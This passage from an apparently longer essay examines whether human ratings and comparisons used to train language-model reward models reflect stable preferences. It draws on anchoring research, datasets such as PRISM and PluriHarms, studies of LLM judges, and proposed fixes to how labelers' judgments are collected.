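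If each labeler has a consistent ranking under any given condition, and each pair of responses gets the same mix of labelers and conditions, the reward model preserves any ordering that all labelers share under all conditions. When every labeler always ranks response B above response A, anyone who ranks A above a third response C must also rank B above C. B therefore wins at least as often as A against every other response, and it always beats A.

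When people disagree, the Borda count does not account for how much each of them cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-advice chatbot with mostly high-income customers. Most customers prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot provide less of it. The students who need the grant lose far more than the majority gains. Averaging ratings could reflect how strongly they need it, but only if people used the same rating scale. The model contradicts a preference of the low-income students that may be perfectly stable, although it is not wrong about the group as a whole, since the group shares no ordering.

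### The target under each view of valuation

How much a reward model can get right depends on which explanation of the 2003 experiments is correct. If people are consistent only because they remember their first answer, little is stable beyond what they believed before anyone asked, such as that a higher wine rating is better. A labeler might then rank a series of responses in an orderly way but would have ranked them differently after another first question. Orderly labels from one session would therefore be poor evidence that a reward model has anything to get right.

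If attitudes are stable and only the response scale is arbitrary, the target contains each person's whole ordering, and comparisons are the ideal data. The main risk is mistaking differences in response scale for differences in quality, as with the pooled ratings.

If people's valuations are fairly steady, anchors can move them only within narrow limits. More trade-offs are then unambiguous, and the overall level of the valuations is partly something the reward model should learn. Comparisons alone would discard that information, so it would make sense to collect numerical valuations as well.

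Whitfill and Slocum asked five labelers for their willingness to pay (WTP) to replace one response with another, for more than 25,000 pairs. In one pair, the worse response to a question about data structures was just an error message, and the WTP was 6.34. In another, both answers were accurate but one was more formal and informative, and the WTP was 0.13. Such numbers could show that a medical error matters more than a spelling error.

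But anchors can move numbers like these, and the labelers did not pay real money. Whitfill and Slocum propose dividing each labeler's answers by the standard deviation of those answers. That would remove the effect of an anchor that multiplied all of one labeler's answers by the same factor, but not the effect of anchors that differed from item to item, like the separate cards in the third experiment by Yoon and colleagues.

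### If the first question made the ordering

An ordering belongs in the target only if it would have been the same after a different first question. A defender of imprinting could object that an ordering may be just as arbitrary as a price. Students who considered paying for a poetry reading apparently ranked longer and shorter readings in the opposite order from students who considered being paid for it. But that ordering is not part of the target, because it changed with the question. How an ordering arose doesn't matter, and Bernheim and Rangel's definition likewise depends only on the pattern of choices, not on the psychology behind them.

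This reply makes the target harder to find. If labelers answered only one version of a question, their answers don't show whether another version would have changed the order. The reply also depends heavily on which elicitations count as reasonable. Excluding an elicitation can add orderings to the target but never remove any. A developer who excluded every format except its own could end up with a nearly complete ranking and count any departure from it as an error.

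Bernheim and Rangel therefore want independent evidence for each exclusion, mainly evidence that the person misunderstood the options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look only left before stepping into the street, although they know that traffic comes from the right. Stepping out doesn't show that they want to be hit. The equivalent for a labeler might be failing to read a long response to the end.

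Asking people which of their conflicting choices to trust does not resolve the conflict. Bernheim and Rangel point out that the answer is just another choice, which is also made under particular circumstances and may conflict with other choices.

### If only obvious differences are stable

Another objection is that stable preferences may exist but be too rare to matter. Ghafouri and colleagues expect them mainly where one response is clearly better. Once a language model writes competent answers, labelers will often have to weigh one merit against another, such as brevity against detail, and those rankings are the least likely to stay the same when the question changes.

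The objection is partly right, but a trade-off can be unambiguous when one side is large enough, as with the $5 and $2 offers for the noise. Obvious differences also still matter once the starting model is competent, because optimization can bring back obvious faults. Whitfill and Slocum cite studies in which preference-based measures rewarded length, polish and flattery, sometimes without addressing factual errors. If a reward model scores a polished false answer above a plain true one, it probably contradicts what people who knew the facts would say if asked in any reasonable way.

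For the remaining trade-offs, people have no stable preference for the reward model to get wrong, but training still acts on its scores. Suppose labelers split 55 to 45 between two responses only because one appeared first. The reward model will then score the favored response about 0.2 points higher. If the two responses start out equally likely and the KL penalty coefficient β is 0.05, training raises the probability of the favored one to 98%.

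Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth training on. They distinguish this from cases in which the person has no preference or the choice depends on wording or presentation order. Even when the weak preference is real, strong optimization can lead the trained model to give A almost every time. The reward model has then ranked the responses correctly, but the resulting behavior reflects a stronger preference than people have.

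### Deciding whether to answer at all

A language model sometimes has to decide whether to refuse a request, and an AI agent has to decide whether to act or stop. These decisions depend on the sign of the best available option's value, meaning whether that option is better or worse than doing nothing. A comparison between two responses cannot determine this sign, because people may prefer B to A when both are helpful or when both are harmful.

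Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, show a problem with a common method in which a language model writes several responses and the system returns the one with the highest score. If all the responses are bad, the system returns the least bad one. In their experiments, it returned more than twice as many unacceptable responses with 32 candidates as with 1.

The zero point also matters when a task can end early. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that two reward functions can differ by a constant and predict the same comparisons, but recommend different behavior in such tasks. Suppose one function gives a robot 1 point for every step and another takes 1 away. Both predict the same comparisons between clips of equal length, but the first rewards the robot for continuing as long as possible and the second rewards it for finishing quickly.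 This is consistent with the result from Rafailov and colleagues, because they add the constant once per response, regardless of length.

Developers can supply a zero point by making refusal one of the options. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), the candidate responses to legal questions include declining to answer, and the comparison rule ranks it above any attempt when the documents provided do not contain an answer. Whether to answer then depends on the gap between the two options' scores, so a constant added to both cancels. But the researchers set this zero point by rule, not by asking people what they prefer.

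Rho and Lee instead propose letting labelers reject all the responses. A response's score is then the logarithm of the odds that people choose it over rejecting everything, so a positive score means it is acceptable. In a test based on film reviews, the system returned 70% fewer unacceptable responses when it applied a threshold to this score. Rho and Lee note that an earlier dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, had a label for when neither response was valid, but its creators used the label only to filter out examples.

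*ZeroPoint* (2026) explains that fixing the zero point cannot improve a model's choice among listed options. Fixing the zero point can only change comparisons with an absolute level, such as the decision to abstain.

The zero point may not be stable either. Rho and Lee assume that people's standards vary with the prompt, which is reasonable because a small error matters more in a factual answer than in a creative one. But standards may also vary with how the question is asked, just as the question affected whether people put a positive or negative value on the poetry reading. The mix of data can also move the zero point. A response that people accept 80% of the time scores 1.39, but if someone rebalances the dataset so that acceptances and rejections are equally common, its score falls to 0. A reward model should therefore learn whether a response is better than nothing only if people give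 the same verdict however they are asked.

### Outputs that no one has compared

The target is what people would say if asked, so it includes responses that no labeler has seen. *ResponseRank* (2025) explains that comparisons can establish the relative scores of two responses only if similar training comparisons connect them. The score of a very unusual response therefore depends on how the reward model extrapolates.

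Skalse and colleagues prove a severe version of this problem for agents that learn a reward in one environment and use it in another. With some types of data, the learned reward can take any value wherever the two environments behave differently. The proof requires a reward that depends on what happens after an action as well as on the action itself, so it does not apply to every reward model.

Optimization makes extrapolation more dangerous because it favors high scores, including mistakenly high ones. The drift penalty limits the damage, according to Rafailov and colleagues, by keeping the language model close to the responses on which the reward model is accurate. Suppose the starting model would write a certain strange response once in a million attempts, and all its other responses have the same score. If the penalty's weight, β, is 1, the reward model must score the strange response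 13.8 points above the others for training to make it as likely as all of them combined. If β is 0.1, about 1.4 points are enough, which is the gap for a response that wins 80% of comparisons.

A reward model might give a high score to a response that people would call nonsense however they were asked, and that score would clearly be wrong. But more comparisons between ordinary responses might never reveal the error. To find it, developers would have to show people the responses that training produces and ask about them in more than one way.

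## What rating data for language models show

Developers rarely ask the same person about the same response twice, so most training data can't show which parts of a judgment would stay the same if the question changed. A few datasets can, at least in part. If raters resemble the students in the 2003 experiments, their scores should shift easily, but their ranking of two responses should be more stable.

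### One greeting, three scores

Ghafouri and colleagues searched for repeated ratings in PRISM, a 2024 dataset in which people chat with language models and score the replies out of 100. They found 44 cases in which one person gave the same reply to the same prompt two scores at least 15 points apart. The average gap was 35 points and the largest was 90. They sorted the cases into four groups.

| Interpretation | Cases | Example | Scores from one person |
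|---|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Preference constructed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Confusion or inattention | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt | 47, 1 |
| Real but unsettled opinion | 1 | Agreement with a political statement about insurrection | 63, 85 |

These groups are the researchers' interpretations, based largely on whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. All 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges therefore ended up under "no real opinion", though the researchers acknowledge that some of those raters may instead have misunderstood the scale.

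The 44 cases also don't show how often people contradict themselves, because the researchers kept only repeats with a gap of 15 points or more. They also report that 136 of 683 pairs of near-identical items (20%) had such a gap. But in about half of those 136 pairs the replies differed, so giving them different scores was not a contradiction. The same problem probably affects the finding that the typical PRISM rater gave conflicting scores on 56% of similar prompts, since the researchers seem to have matched those pairs by prompt alone.

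The repeated ratings show that a single score can be nearly meaningless. One person's scores for a greeting covered almost the whole scale, even though nobody changed the question or introduced an anchor.

### Equivalent and unequal prompts

Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether direction is steadier than level using PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers looked for similar prompts and found seven pairs. They judged three pairs to be the same request in different words. In each of the other four, they judged one prompt to be more harmful, for example because it asked for more graphic detail.

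Ratings of equivalent prompts counted as strongly inconsistent if they were more than 30 points apart. For unequal prompts, a person counted as strongly inconsistent if they rated the milder prompt more than 15 points higher than the other. The table lists the milder prompt's average first.

| Subject of the two prompts | Researchers' judgment | Average ratings | Strongly inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
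| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | Equivalent | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app | Equivalent | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | Equivalent | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Winning the trust of minors online | Unequal | 79.5 and 85.9 | 3.0% |
| A school's student records | Unequal | 28.4 and 51.1 | 7.4% |
| Cruelty to a cat | Unequal | 68.2 and 74.2 | 10.0% |
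| Objects people use for self-injury | Unequal | 63.1 and 68.4 | 11.2% |

Overall, 16.7% of the ratings on equivalent prompts were strongly inconsistent, compared with 7.9% on unequal prompts. One person rated one of the reactor prompts 100 and the other 0.

These percentages look like evidence that direction survives better than level, but they come from different tests. With a cut-off of 15 points for both, 29% of the ratings on equivalent prompts were too far apart. If those gaps fell evenly in both directions, that is about 15% each way, still roughly twice the 7.9% who went the wrong way on unequal prompts. So people did respond to the difference in harm, though not strongly. Only 27% rated the worse prompt more than 15 points higher, and 65% put the two within 15 points of each other. (The paper's main text defines these last two groups differently, but only the definition in its appendix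 is compatible with the average ratings.)

Seven pairs can't support much more than that, especially since one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. The reactor prompts may not be equivalent, because their average ratings differ by 15 points and only one mentions ignoring alarms. Several of the unequal prompts also had ratings near the top of the scale, which left little room to rate the worse one higher. Nobody in PluriHarms compared two prompts directly, so the result concerns the order implied by separate ratings.

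### A cut-off turns a shifting level into a label

Developers often convert ratings into labels, such as "harmful" for anything above 50. Ghafouri and colleagues tested how much such labels depend on who does the rating. For each person, they compared how much ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied within random sets of that person's ratings. The less consistent half of raters, by this measure, rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average than the other half.

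The researchers then simulated panels of five raters who decided by majority vote whether each prompt scored above 50. They report that filtering out the inconsistent raters flipped the label for 18.6% of prompts. In their appendix, which gives counts instead, 17 prompts flipped when only the more consistent raters voted, and 11 flipped when only the less consistent ones did.

Any fixed cut-off is vulnerable to these flips because it depends on the level of the ratings. Suppose the median rating is 45 for one prompt and 30 for another. If everyone's ratings rise by 13 points, the first prompt crosses the cut-off and is labelled harmful while the second is not, although their order and the gap between them haven't changed. A rule that accepts only responses above a certain score has the same weakness.

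These results don't justify dropping the inconsistent raters. Someone who rates a mild privacy question 10 and a serious breach of privacy 90 varies more within the theme than someone who rates both 90. The measure may therefore count people as inconsistent for noticing differences, which could also explain why the "inconsistent" raters seemed more permissive. The researchers leave open whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency improves a reward model. They found that demographic, political and psychological traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so developers could not use them to screen raters in advance.

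### Ratings and comparisons of the same responses

A more direct test is to collect both ratings and comparisons. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) did this for responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open language model. The study collected ratings of single responses from 1 to 7, and comparisons between pairs of the same responses, in which people could call the two equal. Checking which response in each pair had the higher rating gave a different result from the direct comparison for about 60% of 500 pairs.

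| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both methods gave the same verdict | 40.6% |
| Ratings tied, but the comparison had a winner | 27.5% |
| Comparison tied, but the ratings differed | 17.5% |
| The methods favored opposite responses | 14.2% |

Most of the disagreement therefore involved a tie. When both methods produced a winner, they picked the same one about two times in three.

Some of the remaining disagreement is probably between people rather than methods, since different annotators could supply the ratings and the comparisons. The researchers separately found that one person's comparison matched the majority verdict of three others 62.7% of the time, giving half credit when only one side called a tie. Scored the same way, the ratings and comparisons in the table match 63% of the time. So changing the question caused about as much disagreement as changing the person, and the headline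 figure of 60% is weak evidence about whether one person's order would stay the same when the question changes.

How people evaluated the responses affected which reward model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both supplied by GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people compared the chosen responses with a reference model's, the reward model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people rated the responses instead, the gains were 4.3 points for the model trained on comparisons and 5 for the one trained on ratings.

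A direct choice can also produce a difference where ratings show almost none. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants rated annotations by a human and an AI system about equally when judging them sentence by sentence. When asked which annotator they preferred overall, 43.9% chose the AI system and 23.4% chose the human. The researchers suspect that the AI system's formatting and coherence stood out more when people considered the annotations as a whole.

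Individual comparisons aren't very stable even when the question stays the same. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons of model responses after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 cases. As expected, they were less consistent when they had first called a response "slightly better" rather than "much better".

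Pooling many comparisons gives a much steadier result. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot responses, repeatedly split its human comparisons into random halves and estimated preferences from each half. The two sets of estimates had a reliability of about 0.97, where 1 is perfect. But as with the two reward models fitted to halves of one dataset, this agreement can't reveal a bias that both halves share.

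### Comparisons that style can sway

Developers increasingly use language models as judges in place of human labelers, which makes it easy to test how the format of a question affects the verdict. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested four open models as judges. They recorded which response in each pair the judge preferred. They then had another model rewrite the losing response to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, with instructions not to change the facts, and asked the judge again.

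The verdict flipped in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the two responses, but in 9% when it scored each one separately. This resembles the finding that context affects shoppers' choices more than it affects the prices they name.

Scores may be less sensitive to style partly because they are coarse. When both responses followed their instructions equally well, the judges' scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases, while direct comparisons tied in only 2% to 7%. A slight impression of confidence can decide a comparison between nearly equal responses without raising a score from 6 to 7. But the scores still reflected some differences between responses. When the researchers made a response that broke an instruction sound more assertive, scores identified the better response about as accurately as before, while comparisons became much less accurate.

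The comparisons were also sometimes inconsistent with one another. In a separate test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model ranked A above B and B above C but not A above C in 10.8% of cases, and a larger version did so in 7.6%.

The study used no human raters, and its judges are well behind current models. The test with the 35% figure also does not show that users would be wrong to like the more assertive version. Still, the results weaken the case that comparisons are the safe format. Comparisons remove differences in how raters use a scale, but they can also lead raters to rank responses by irrelevant differences in style, which a reward model then learns as a preference about quality.

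### Anchoring a judge on purpose

*Anchors in the Machine* (2025) reviews several studies in which irrelevant numbers shifted language models' estimates. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether the same happens when models grade responses. They gave eight models 20 fixed texts to score from 0 to 5. In one condition, they also told the models that the text was a revision, which attempt it was, and what score it had received before. They drew that prior score at random from 0 to just under 4, so it was unrelated to the text's quality.

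Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average in this condition. The reduction ranged from 0.03 points for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With an acceptance threshold of 4, the share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 14 for GPT-4.1.

This is only loosely comparable to the social security experiments. The models had no way to know that the prior score was random, and a low score from an earlier reviewer would normally be informative. The prompt also added details other than the number. On one creative writing task, telling GPT-4.1 that the text was a revision lowered its average score from 5.00 to 4.80, and adding the attempt number and prior score lowered it to 4.36. The size of the prior score barely changed the probabilities of the possible scores on that task, though lower prior scores did reduce the model's scores further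 on a summary. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) uses a cleaner design for factual estimates, presenting the same number either as the output of a random-number generator or as a figure from a reliable source.

Instructions did not reliably stop earlier scores or labels from influencing GPT-4.1's judgments. On one summary, telling the model to disregard earlier scores left the effect about as large as before (0.46 points, compared with 0.43), and asking it to reason step by step increased the effect to 0.63. When GPT-4.1 classified marketing messages, a wrong earlier label reduced its accuracy from 76% to 68%, but telling it to disregard the label eliminated the drop.

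Kapetanovic and colleagues used only one response per task, so their experiment shows that a prior score shifts the level of ratings, but not whether it changes the order in which responses are ranked. If both responses in a pair came with the same prior score, their order would probably stay the same, as it did for the two wines. If only the better response had a prior score, a 0.7-point reduction in its rating could easily rank it below the worse one.

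No published experiment seems to have shown human raters an irrelevant number before they score model responses. The closest studies show people suggestions from an AI system. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) compares annotators who see labels suggested by a language model with annotators who see none, but a suggested label is meant to be informative. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) had people correct an AI system's labels on tables of emissions data, and the accuracy of the first three sets of labels did not affect how people handled the next seven. That is some evidence against a lasting first impression, but the tables had correct answers, so people had less need to rely on a first impression. It is therefore unknown whether anchors move human scores for chatbot responses as much as they move the prices people will pay for keyboards.

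### Prices for better responses

To find out which improvements matter most, Whitfill and Slocum had their labelers rank two responses and then put a price on getting the better one. Labelers reported that doing both took 6% to 10% longer than ranking alone.

The prices helped identify which model a labeler preferred. In one experiment, labelers judged responses to three prompts and then chose between two models that differed only on those prompts. An algorithm that used the prices picked the labeler's preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for one that used only the rankings. In the 48 cases where the algorithms disagreed, the one with prices matched the labeler's choice 92% of the time. But the same people supplied the prices and the final choice, so some of the agreement may come from labelers trying to be consistent with their earlier answers.

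The results from full training are weaker. The models trained with and without prices both matched the labelers' rankings on about 51% of test pairs, barely better than chance. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet weighted the pairs by importance, the model trained with prices matched 49% and the other 46%. This gain is small, but the weights used to measure it didn't come from the labelers' own prices.

Anchoring could change how much a pair counts in training, but not the ranking within the pair, because labelers settle that before they name a price. Suppose each price acts as an anchor for the next, as strongly as the cards did in the third experiment by Yoon and colleagues (26 cents per dollar). A labeler who had just priced an improvement at 6.34 would then price the next one about 1.60 higher than a labeler who had just priced one at 0.13. An error of that size would be much larger than a true value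 of 0.13, but an improvement worth 6.34 would still be priced clearly higher. Prices could therefore still show that a useless error message matters more than a slightly informal tone, even if they couldn't show which of two improvements in tone matters more.

Some of the labelers used a different scale, on which they rated everything relative to a reference improvement worth 1. Like a reference point for damages awards, this should make people's numbers more consistent but no less arbitrary.

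### Repairs to data collection

In the training data that Whitfill and Slocum collected, no two labelers priced the same pair. Dividing each labeler's prices by their standard deviation therefore corrects for personal scales only if every labeler saw a similar mix of improvements. A labeler who saw more serious errors would give larger and more varied prices, and the division would shrink them as if that person simply used bigger numbers. The easiest fix is to have all labelers judge some of the same items, so that a developer can tell whether a labeler saw worse errors or just uses bigger numbers. The labelers did share a small test set, on which they agreed about 67% of the time.

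Developers who collect ratings can also use only the differences between one rater's scores for responses to the same prompt. This removes each person's tendency to score high or low, so pooled ratings can't reverse an order that everyone shares. The PRISM repeats suggest that both scores should come from the same session, since a score can move by tens of points between sessions. For AI judges, *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes a related method in which the judge sees the same scored example before scoring each of four candidate responses. The example may shift the overall level of the scores, but all four candidates have the same anchor. If a judge doesn't need an earlier score, leaving it out of the prompt is safer than telling the judge to ignore it.

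Raters should also repeat some questions later, because orderly scores from a single session may only reflect memory. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 others in between. In their example, adding 500 repeats to a project with 10,000 annotations raises the cost from $5,000 to $5,250. For important datasets, they also recommend writing 10% to 15% of the questions in two equivalent ways and giving different wordings to different raters.

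Showing a rater the same comparison twice would not reveal a bias that affects both answers in the same way, such as a preference for whichever response appears on the left. The second showing should therefore swap the positions of the two responses and come after different items than the first did. If developers also randomized which item each rater sees first, they could check whether first answers imply the same ranking of responses as later ones.

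Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest giving raters an "unsure" option. Without one, a person with no preference has to give a verdict that looks the same as a real preference. Bansal and colleagues let people call two responses equal, which they did for 31% of pairs. The standard method for training on comparisons doesn't use ties, so the researchers left them out of that training. A developer who kept the ties could use them to find pairs where a large gap between the reward model's scores is suspicious.

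Developers could also use the repeated and reworded questions to collect the stable pairs they need for counting a reward model's misses. This would leave far fewer pairs than the original data. In the 500 pairs from Bansal and colleagues, ratings and comparisons gave the same winner for 27%, and adding a third way of asking would probably lower that share.
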